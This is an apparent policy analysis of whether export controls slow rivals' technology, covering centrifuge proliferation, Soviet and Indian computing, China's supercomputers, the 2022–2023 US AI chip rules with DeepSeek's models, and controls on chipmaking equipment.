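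Kemp concludes that simple centrifuges are within reach of nearly every state, including many developing ones, so restricting the supply of technology can't stop their spread. The technology was a barrier at first, but that barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make centrifuges. He would put much more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons. Most of the countries on his list never built a weapon. Italy and Sweden, for instance, had the option of building one but didn't.

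Kemp argues that black-market help mattered less than is commonly believed and sometimes hurt the programs that received it. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole Dutch centrifuge designs in 1975 and later sold them to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The drawings were incomplete and the centrifuge was very hard to make, so Kemp thinks Pakistan would probably have succeeded sooner with a simple design of its own.

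His figures have a selection problem because they mostly describe countries that succeeded. They show that many countries could do without imports, but not how often a country that tried would fail.

Defenders of export controls argue that they have slowed weaker states, and Kemp accepts much of this. He told MIT News that Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked the institutions to run a research programme, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. A state that can't buy a part has to organise engineers to make it and work out why early attempts fail. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reads Kemp's article similarly, saying that controls force states to develop the technology themselves and spend time troubleshooting. *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, from the Federation of American Scientists, goes further, arguing that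 the materials, parts and precision tools needed for centrifuges are unusual enough for governments to monitor the trade and limit the spread of the technology.

Controls may also limit the quality of a country's centrifuges. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's view that they still help to restrict higher-performance models. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, early centrifuges from the European firm Urenco did at most one separative work unit (the standard measure of enrichment) a year, while its later carbon-fibre machines did close to 100. A bomb's worth of uranium takes very roughly 5,000 units, so a country would need about 5,000 of the early machines to enrich that much in a year, but only about 50 of the best ones. Denying a state the better machines therefore makes its plant larger, more expensive and easier to find, although the state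 can still enrich enough uranium for a bomb if it has enough poor ones.

Iran's record might be evidence of this. Iran Watch's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* reports that Iran worked on more than 20 advanced types over about two decades but did not field a robust replacement for its first model. Export controls could explain that, but so could sabotage, diplomacy or the bad designs Iran got from Khan.

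In 1954 Brazil tried to buy centrifuges from a German firm, but the US occupation authorities blocked the sale, according to papers published by the National Security Archive. Brazil still had German centrifuges running by March 1959, but they were poor machines, and it started over with a better type twenty years later.

### Soviet computing under CoCom

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, in 1949 to restrict strategic exports to communist countries. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes computing equipment as a particular target over the committee's 45 years. The embargo was never total, because members approved individual sales.

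Soviet mathematics was excellent, and Sergei Lebedev's group in Kyiv had a working electronic computer in 1950. Lebedev's BESM-6, a domestic design of the 1960s, came close to the Western state of the art, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). But Soviet factories struggled to mass-produce reliable chips and disk drives, and customers got little software or maintenance with their machines.

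At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union and its partners gave up trying to outdo the West and decided to clone IBM's System/360. IBM had designed this family of computers, announced in 1964, so that every model could run the same programs. A successful copy could therefore run a huge library of existing software. Planners expected 35,000 of the clones, called Ryad, to be running across the Warsaw Pact by 1980.

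The first Ryads came out in the early 1970s, about eight years after IBM's announcement. Later that decade, Time magazine described even the latest Soviet computers as 10 to 20 times slower than current American ones. The top Ryad design, not yet in use, performed 1.5 million operations a second, while the American Cyber 76 performed up to 12 million. If the best speeds were doubling about every two years, a factor of 10 to 20 means a lag of seven to nine years, which is roughly consistent with the Ryad dates. A planned Soviet machine, the BESM-10, was designed to be slightly faster than the Cyber, but it did not appear on schedule.

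So the lag was real, and it lasted. Historians disagree about how much of it came from the embargo.

Much of the damage to Soviet computing looks self-inflicted, although *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) treats the embargo as part of a successful American strategy against a rival that bought and stole computer technology instead of creating it. Soviet factory managers earned their bonuses by meeting output targets, and installing a computer risked missing those targets for a benefit that might never come. Copying also guarantees a lag, because engineers can't begin to clone a machine until its maker has shipped it, and by the time they have worked out how to build it, the maker is selling the next one. The decision to clone IBM machines therefore made it very unlikely that the Soviet Union would ever catch up in mainstream computers, whatever CoCom allowed.

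However, the embargo may have pushed Moscow towards copying in the first place. Cappiello takes roughly this position in *Minding the Gap*, a thesis that follows the two sides' policies together. In this account, changes in Western controls led to changes in Soviet policy, and the combination widened the gap between the two sides far more than anyone had anticipated.

Western Europe gives a rough idea of what might have happened without an embargo. British, French and German computer makers could buy American components and hire people trained in America, yet they trailed IBM for most of the period. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have lagged somewhat anyway. The embargo probably hurt Soviet manufacturing more than design. Engineers could learn a design from a smuggled computer or a stolen manual, but a factory also needed production equipment, clean materials and years of practice,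 which are harder to steal. This is a judgement, and nobody has a good way to measure the embargo's effect on each.

### India's Crays and the PARAM

In the mid-1980s India wanted an American supercomputer, a Cray X-MP, to forecast the weather. The US government worried that Indian scientists would also use it for nuclear weapons and missiles. It refused the model India had asked for and eventually approved a less powerful one under restrictions. This may be why *Supercomputing in India*, by the state centre that built India's own machine (C-DAC), calls the episode a denial, while the UN's industrial development agency (UNIDO) refers to delays.

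India had capable computer scientists, and the research on parallel computing, in which many processors split one job, was public. Indian industry couldn't make advanced processors, but it could buy transputers, cheap processors that the British firm Inmos had designed to be linked together. The controls were far tighter on complete supercomputers than on the parts India could use to build one.

According to UNIDO, India decided in 1987 to build its own supercomputer because of the delays over the Cray and a belief that India could do the work itself. The government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 and asked it to build a parallel computer with a peak speed above one gigaflop, or a billion arithmetic operations a second. C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work.

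The project cost 37 crore rupees (370 million), while an advanced Cray cost up to 30 crore, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993). For somewhat more than the price of one foreign machine, India got a design it could build again. Later PARAMs sold for about $350,000. Buyers included universities in Britain, Canada and Germany and two research institutes in Russia, so the refusal created a small supplier outside American control.

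With PARAM, India had roughly matched what it had asked to buy several years before, but the fastest computers had improved in the meantime. Cray's C90, introduced in 1991, had a peak of 16 gigaflops. A parallel computer of that period also reached its peak speed only on programs rewritten for it, and weather models were not easy to rewrite. The common account of PARAM as a simple failure of export controls therefore overstates what the machine could do.

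Americans argued over the result at the time. In a press report that *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reproduces, Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called a later failed Cray sale to India a horror story for both American business and nonproliferation. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group that campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the same episode vindicated the policy, because India had been forced to build its own supercomputer and he saw making things difficult as the point. They could both be right about the facts, since Workman was concerned with lost sales and influence and Milhollin with the years of delay. Neither account is evidence that the controls slowed an Indian weapon. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, long before it had a supercomputer, and it tested several more in 1998.

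The number of projects also rose. The rules barred Crays from Indian space and nuclear research, so the country's main nuclear laboratory and a defence research group each built their own supercomputers (*Fray over Cray*, Down To Earth). By the mid-1990s about a dozen Indian institutions were assembling their own machines, and C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs. Cray then returned to the Indian market with much better computers than the one the US government had withheld. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, suspected that the Americans had come back partly to keep an Indian industry from developing.

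### Intel's chips and the Tianhe-2

In early 2015 the world's fastest supercomputer was the Tianhe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology had built with processors from the American company Intel. The university planned to double the machine's peak speed that year to 110 petaflops (a petaflop is a million gigaflops) by adding more of them, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*.

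In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship its Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied for one and the department refused. In February 2015 the department added four Chinese supercomputing institutions to its Entity List, saying the Tianhe machines were believed to be used for "nuclear explosive activities", as CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* reports. Other Chinese customers could still buy Xeons.

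Some specialists predicted the ban would backfire. On a mailing list for supercomputer engineers, Kilian Cavalotti, in *US bans Intel Xeon exports to China's Supercomputer centers* (2015), expected no successor to the Tianhe-2 built on Xeon Phi chips soon, and "a clear path for China to fund the development" of its own processors.

In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking at 93 petaflops, nearly three times the Tianhe-2's measured speed. All 40,960 of its processors were Chinese-designed. Commentators readily concluded that the ban had led to it.

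The dates don't support that, because the 16 months between the February listing and the June ranking are too short to design a new processor, manufacture it and install 40,000 of them. Work on the Sunway line went back at least a decade, and in 2011 an earlier machine, the Sunway BlueLight, ran on Chinese ShenWei processors at close to one petaflop. The Tianhe-2 also used some Chinese chips alongside the Intel ones. China was funding its own processors well before Washington refused it any, probably because its planners expected a refusal eventually. The ban may well have brought this existing effort more money and a stronger political argument.

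The refusal delayed the project it targeted. The university replaced the Xeon Phis with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded Tianhe-2 entered the ranking in June 2018, about three years after the planned date.

The TaihuLight was also weaker than its ranking implied. The ranking uses a test that mainly measures raw arithmetic speed, which China had matched before it matched other parts of the machine. On a companion test that depends much more on memory, the TaihuLight reached about 0.37 petaflops, compared with 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2.

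The next milestone was exascale, a thousand petaflops. China almost certainly reached it before the United States, whose first exascale machine, Frontier at Oak Ridge, passed the mark in May 2022. By most accounts, a Sunway successor called OceanLight passed it in March 2021 and a new Tianhe did so later that year. China submitted neither machine to the public ranking, and the evidence comes from published research done on them and from people who had seen the results. The US Department of Commerce published *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) in April, a few weeks after OceanLight's reported run.

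The third of China's three exascale designs is perhaps the best evidence that controls can work. Sugon based it on processors made under licence from the American firm AMD. The US government put Sugon on the Entity List in June 2019, and the company apparently did not finish the machine, since none has publicly appeared. The other two teams used their own processors and finished their machines.

American projects were also delayed, although they faced no embargo. Intel and Cray had promised the US Department of Energy a 180-petaflop machine called Aurora for 2018, using the same Xeon Phi family. Intel abandoned the product line and redesigned Aurora around different chips, and the machine did not pass exascale until 2024. A comparison of Chinese and American delivery dates that ignored this history would wrongly attribute some of the effects of Intel's failure to Chinese progress or to the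 export controls.

### How long the second country usually took

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tabulated when countries had acquired past strategic technologies. He wanted to know whether the first project to build a very capable AI might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. The United States and the Soviet Union were the first two countries to acquire each technology in his table.

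| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | under 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 1 year |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 5 years |

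Some of the gaps depend on definitions. The Soviet device of 1953 was not a true two-stage hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union first tested one in November 1955, and counting from that test lengthens the gap from nine months to three years. The first American in space made only a short suborbital flight, and no American orbited the Earth until February 1962. The table dates missiles by when they entered service, but the Soviet Union had flown one over intercontinental range in 1957, before the United States did.

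Depending on which fusion bomb one counts, three or four of the six gaps fall within 12 months, the limit for calling AI projects near-simultaneous. In each of those cases, the second country was already working hard on the same thing when the first succeeded. The fission bomb is the only entry for which the leader tried to buy up an essential raw material, and its gap is one of the two longest. But the longest gap, for multiple warheads, involved no such attempt, so a lag of four or five years can occur without one.

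A long gap also need not be decisive. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of the book *Superintelligence* led by KatjaGrace, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities during its atomic monopoly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and most of its factories to Germany, and that a handful of early bombs would probably have led it to invade the rest of Europe.

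## The 2022 and 2023 chip rules and DeepSeek

The United States first restricted AI chip exports to the whole of China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model about as good as the best one OpenAI was selling. Different commentators have cited this as proof that the controls failed, hadn't started to work, or backfired. Which of them is right depends partly on which chips DeepSeek used and when it could buy them.

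### Two thresholds and a fuse

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips. The arithmetic threshold was equal to 4,800 on BIS's TPP scale. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the data threshold as 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so slow links waste much of the chips' speed. Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the A100, had a TPP of just under 5,000 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

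Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could comply by slowing the links. It sold the A100 in China with links of 400 gigabytes a second and called it the A800. It did the same with the newer H100 and called that version the H800.

Gregory Allen, who runs the AI centre at CSIS and used to work on AI policy at the Defense Department, interviewed officials about the 2022 rule. *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), his testimony to a House committee, reports that they had expected Chinese buyers to be stuck with the V100, a chip from 2017. They thought Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip around the rule. But Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture, and it made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s. The H800 took some minor re-engineering. Former officials told Allen that the flaw was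 clear inside the government by December 2022, ten months before it was corrected.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year between the two rules. Together these equal about 155,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. The A100s that China bought in the two years before the first rule equal about 62,000 H100s, although that estimate is less certain. By this measure, China's stock of legally bought Nvidia AI chips more than tripled in the year after the first rule. Nvidia reported more than $9 billion in sales to China over roughly the same period, including some chips that have little to do with AI.

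| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Link speed, GB per second | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule | Estimated legal sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | licence needed | licence needed | 198,000 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | free to sell | licence needed | 121,000 |
| H100 | 16,000 | 900 | licence needed | licence needed | none |
| H800 | 16,000 | 400 | free to sell | licence needed | 116,000 |

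In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed condition. CSET notes that Nvidia had designed its Chinese products around that condition. A total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under the rule. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) also lists a second threshold, a TPP of 1,600 combined with a "performance density" of 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip, and BIS added it to prevent future workarounds. Without it, a designer could stay under 4,800 by making smaller chips and letting the customer combine more of them.

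### DeepSeek-V3 and its cost

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. By mid-2022, High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s, as did only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms. Fast trading benefits from cutting small delays in data centres, so the fund already employed engineers who were good at this. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up DeepSeek in 2023 to work towards general AI.

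DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. DeepSeek (2024) reports training it on 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of the H800s China had bought. The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), or about eight weeks on that cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the cost comes to $5.576 million.

Many newspapers compared that figure with the hundreds of millions that American companies were spending. DeepSeek cautioned in its paper that the figure leaves out earlier research and all the trial runs on designs, methods and data. The figure also counts the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for two months. Allen says it leaves out post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, but DeepSeek's table includes 5,000 GPU-hours for that stage.

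The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, put the group's spending on servers at $1.63 billion. It listed 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 of the weaker H20s and 10,000 A100s. Nobody could legally sell an H100 to China, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any it used. DeepSeek's account of its hardware is believable, at least for V3, because several of its methods suit a chip with slow links to other chips.

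### How the methods save compute

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. This design, called a *mixture of experts*, gives the model a large capacity while using only a small part of it at a time. A well-known weakness of the design is that if the router keeps picking the same experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while the others wait. DeepSeek therefore added a small adjustment to the score the router uses to pick each expert, lowering it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused.

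As a model writes, it keeps a record of the earlier tokens, which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. DeepSeek compressed this record, which according to Allen made the model's working memory 93% more efficient in V2, the previous model.

DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy arithmetic, where developers more often used 16-bit ones. This doubles the speed in theory and saves memory. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can make everything scaled along with it less accurate. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups to limit this effect, and regularly moved running totals into a more precise format. In tests on smaller models, the error measured during training stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

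Communication between chips was the other big problem. DeepSeek spread the experts across 64 chips in eight servers, and without further changes the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, paired two pieces of work so that a chip could compute one while the data for the other was in transit. The links inside a server carried 160 gigabytes a second and the links between servers only 50, so DeepSeek's software sent each token to at most four servers and then used the faster internal links to pass it to the right chips. DeepSeek also saved enough memory to avoid splitting single calculations across several chips, a common technique that needs very fast links.

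Only some of this is specific to the H800. Nvidia had slowed the links inside each server, but the links between servers were as fast as those in an ordinary H100 cluster, so the four-server limit would have saved time for an American company too. The mixture-of-experts design was already several years old. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces it to a Google translation system of 2020 and to Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, and concludes that V3's architecture built on earlier work.

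### How far behind OpenAI

DeepSeek built its next model, R1, by training V3 to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this kind, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 on 5 December. R1 roughly matched the full o1 and came out on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the preview and less than seven weeks after the full version.

Release dates somewhat understate DeepSeek's lag, because a company may hold a finished model for months, and OpenAI had already announced o1's successor in December. Allen judges that DeepSeek's January models were comparable to the best American models of the previous summer. A lag of four to seven months seems about right, which means the two projects were nearly simultaneous.

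The lag formula would have predicted a longer lag. If SemiAnalysis is right, DeepSeek's chips came to about 28,000 H100e. The largest American cluster in early 2025, xAI's, had 200,000 H100s, about seven times as many. With R = 7 and methods that triple efficiency each year, the formula gives nine to eleven months. But large American developers had to divide their chips among many jobs, which would have narrowed the real gap in chips. OpenAI had also shown that this kind of training worked, so rivals knew where to look. DeepSeek probably also trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models, since early versions of V3 sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT.

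### Whether the controls failed

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the policy rests on an outdated view of AI. Developers can now improve a model through better algorithms and designs as well as more hardware, so chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. A 2026 article in Lawfare reports that the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of tighter controls.

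AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concludes more narrowly that chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in the quality of Chinese models but may have made it harder to serve them to many users. After R1 came out, DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new sign-ups and restricted outside developers' access. It blamed cyberattacks, but a chip shortage is the more likely explanation. The evidence that the controls limited serving is mixed, though, because press reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips were unused, many of them in badly run state data centres.

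A narrow gap doesn't show whether the controls had an effect unless we have some idea of what the gap would have been without them. Allen thinks China might have been ahead by 2025 without the controls, since its leading firms had been spending nearly as much on data centres as their American counterparts. Like CNAS, he also says that chips withheld from China mostly went to American customers. Both points are reasonable, but the first is a guess that no one can check. The best evidence that the controls had some effect comes from Liang, who said in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

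### Whether they had started to work

Defenders of the controls reply that V3 is very weak evidence about their effect, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had sold legally. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* dates their full effect to October 2023 and notes that the next generation of American chips had barely begun to ship when R1 appeared. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) blames smuggling, weak oversight of chipmakers, and slow updates to the rules, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile. Allen expected the controls to matter most over the next few rounds of growth, when American clusters would be ten or a hundred times larger.

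This explanation of V3 is convincing. The 2022 rule allowed exports of the chips that DeepSeek used, and a training cluster stays useful for years after its owner buys it. V3 is therefore evidence about the effects of a badly drafted rule.

The claim works less well as a general defence, because a supporter can always say that the real effect is still to come. It did at least include the prediction that the gap would widen as the H800s aged, but by mid-2026 that had not clearly happened. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) describes Chinese developers catching up with the help of American chips. Even that is a poor test of the 2023 rule, because the prediction was about a China that couldn't get those chips, and many of them reached Chinese developers through smuggling, foreign rentals or later licences.

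### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that the controls may have sped up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to innovate with less computing power. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, likewise called China's efficiency gains a direct response to the restrictions.

Allen's main objection is that every leading AI company already had an enormous financial reason to seek efficiency and was doing so. High-Flyer was obsessed with efficiency before there were any controls. V3's savings also fit the existing trend of roughly threefold a year. An American company that finds such a saving usually uses it to build a better model, so outsiders may never see a cheap one. A reply in The Wire China adds that scarce compute limits experiments as well as encouraging efficiency. If having less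 compute produced better research, start-ups with hardly any would be leading the field.

But Allen concedes that Chinese firms concentrated on efficiency, and on the kinds that suited the H800, because that was the most attractive research open to them. Every AI developer has an incentive to use chips efficiently, but a company that can buy another 20,000 has less reason to spend months rewriting the software that moves data between them. DeepSeek's engineers even wrote some of that software in a language close to the chip's machine code.

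The controls probably changed what DeepSeek worked on more than how fast it progressed. Compressed memory, 8-bit arithmetic and the mixture of experts are useful on any chip, and American companies quickly studied DeepSeek's versions for their own models. DeepSeek's work on slow links between chips seems more likely to have resulted from the rule, but much of it only recovered performance that an H100 would have had anyway, so it is hard to count as a gain for China.

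### Whether efficiency can replace compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study led by Hans Gundlach at MIT, gives reasons to doubt the assumption behind all of this, that a developer with good methods and few chips can keep up. His team trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, all the improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the standard type of network before the transformer, on which nearly all current language models are based. Multiplying the separate savings would have suggested a gain of 21.7 times.

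The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about 8-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one, and it reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023. Together, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, which also helps more at large scale, explain 88% of the total gain in efficiency (measured in logarithms). The paper suggests that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may therefore slow algorithmic progress.

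The extrapolation is very long, since V3 has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments, which had 29 million. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out training for reasoning, which is what DeepSeek copied fastest. Still, other researchers have taken up the central finding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version in which better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough training compute to use them.

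In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations behind DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and estimated the hardware and total computation used in the paper that introduced each one. A researcher limited to eight H100s could still have developed about half of them. The transformer came out of experiments on a single machine with eight chips, which were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

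The two studies disagree on that point, partly because Barnett counts every innovation equally, while Gundlach's team finds that one or two account for most of the gain. The transformer shows how both could be right, since it took little compute to invent but delivers its full benefit only in very large training runs. Researchers may also need large runs to find out which inventions made with little compute will keep working at scale. Barnett accepts that his figures leave out failed experiments and much of this later testing, though he also thinks that researchers with less compute would learn to use it more carefully. His conclusion also weakens over time, because the hardware behind a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year. On that trend, the median would be around 1,000 H100s by 2028, which DeepSeek could easily supply but a university group probably couldn't.

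Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, come at the problem from the other end and ask how much good extra compute does the leader. In their model, one developer always spends $1,000 on training while another starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times more each year. Both benefit equally as chips and algorithms improve. Performance is measured by *loss*, the error a model makes in predicting text, which falls more and more slowly as compute grows:

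loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is the effective compute and 1.7 is the error that no model can remove. With the paper's growth rates, the gap in loss between the two developers peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much. Gundlach and his co-authors mention US export controls among the policies that would need rethinking, because limits on compute may not keep frontier capability from spreading.

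In the same model, however, the small developer falls further behind in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. It needs 1.9 years to make the progress that the leader makes in one, so it reaches the leader's year-ten performance more than nine years late. Whether that matters depends on how much ability the last 0.09 in loss represents. The paper notes that small differences in loss can hide large differences in ability, especially when a task has many steps or two systems compete directly. It also leaves open whether the result holds for models trained with reinforcement learning, as R1 was. The data on real models trained with limited resources were inconclusive.

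The two papers that Gundlach led also give conflicting rates of algorithmic progress. *Meek Models* assumes that algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year for everyone, while the later paper puts the improvement for small runs at as little as 20-fold in a decade. If the $1,000 developer improved at that slower rate, the gap would peak more than a year later and twice as high, at about 0.41. That is probably too pessimistic, since the 20-fold figure comes from runs far smaller than $1,000 would buy, but it does suggest that the convergence would be slower than the original model implies.

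DeepSeek is a long way from either extreme. It had a few thousand chips for one training run and tens of thousands in all, enough to use methods that need scale. It also published those methods, so American companies could apply them to much larger clusters, and efficiency gains that everyone shares don't change R. DeepSeek doesn't seem to think efficiency can replace computing power, since one of its job advertisements described general AI as the product of model, data and computing power.

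### Open weights and the number of projects

DeepSeek publicly released the weights of V3 and R1, along with papers that explain how it made them. Another developer gains more from the weights than from the papers, because it can run the model at once, adapt it or train it further without repeating the $5.6 million training run or the experiments that led up to it. A company short of chips may have its own reason to release weights, since others can then serve the model on their hardware.

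Researchers at American universities reproduced parts of DeepSeek's work within weeks. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes Chimera, a family of models that an outside team built by combining the weights of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek also showed that a small ordinary model can learn to reason from the outputs of a large reasoning model, using very little compute.

Chinese competitors had the same access. The clearest case is Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. Its architecture closely follows V3's, with the same compressed memory but more experts. By 2026 Lawfare counted five Chinese model families at or near the frontier: DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax, Kimi and GLM. On OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models' share rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models. That share measures popularity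 with developers who care about price, so it is weak evidence of capability.

The companies behind all five families were already building language models before V3 came out, and Alibaba had been releasing versions of Qwen since 2023. DeepSeek's open releases cut the time that methods take to pass from one Chinese developer to the next, which is *d* in the lag formula. Developers that might have trailed DeepSeek by a year could start from its design and finish within months of it. If DeepSeek was four to seven months behind OpenAI, several of them could then fall inside the same 12-month window.

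The chip rules could not prevent this, because they applied to hardware and DeepSeek was giving away designs and weights. The rules may still have limited what each company could do next. The five had to share China's restricted supply of chips, and downloading a rival's latest model doesn't provide the compute to train a better one.

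## The controls on chipmaking equipment and China's own AI chips

Chinese AI developers can buy chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers without an American licence. The supply of these chips depends on manufacturing machines and memory, and the leading makers of both are in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

### Why controls on machines take longer to work

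A ban on chip sales reduces the buyer's compute as soon as existing orders run out, but a ban on chipmaking machines has little effect at first because the buyer's factories keep running the machines they already have. The loss comes a few years later, when those factories would have moved to a finer process or added production lines, and it recurs every year because each missing machine would have kept making chips. Feith's testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), similarly distinguishes between the compute China gets now from finished chips and the chips it could make in the future with the right equipment.

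Chipmaking machines are harder to smuggle than chips. An EUV lithography machine weighs 165 tons, ASML is the only seller, and only a handful of companies have ever bought one. But a control on machines doesn't affect those already sold, and it permanently stops being effective once the restricted country can build equivalents.

According to AI Frontiers, US officials began urging the Dutch government in 2018 to block sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to SMIC, China's leading, partly state-owned chip manufacturer. SMIC would otherwise have received its first EUV machine in 2019. BIS restricted other advanced chipmaking tools in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed with similar controls. BIS had tightened its rules twice by December 2024, when it added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

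The controls still have gaps. According to Feith, American firms can still export to Chinese customers from plants outside the United States, and Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell those customers tools, parts and servicing. The memory rule also came late. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms bought roughly 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before it took effect.

### Advanced chips from older machines

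Without EUV, SMIC has to use the older DUV machines. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, about 14 times that of EUV, so they can't print the finest lines of an advanced chip in one pass. SMIC instead splits one layer's pattern across two or more masks, a technique called *multipatterning*. It exposes the wafer through the first mask, etches it, coats it again and exposes it through the next, so the new lines fall between the old ones.

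Every extra pass takes machine time that could have gone to another wafer. The passes must also align to within a few nanometres, and small errors ruin chips. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to a House committee, says multipatterning severely reduces *yield* (the share of chips that work) and raises the cost of each chip.

Low yield is worst for large chips, and AI chips are very large. Epoch AI gives an example based on a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these chips work and defects fall at random across the wafer, the yield for a chip of area A is:

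yield = 0.70^(A/137)

A chip of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest anyone can make, would have a yield of only 12%. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, joins two pieces of silicon (*dies*) of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. By this formula, the smaller dies have a yield of 35% instead of 18%, and a wafer produces more than three times as many good ones. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank them. The smaller dies also make the chip slower. On paper, a 910C does about 80% as much arithmetic per second as an H100, and a 950 does about half as much.

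Huawei could use large dies in the 910C partly because SMIC didn't make many of them. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei's intermediaries in 2023 and 2024, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

SMIC's chips are also less dense. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser, but TSMC's will have improved too. Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last until 2030.

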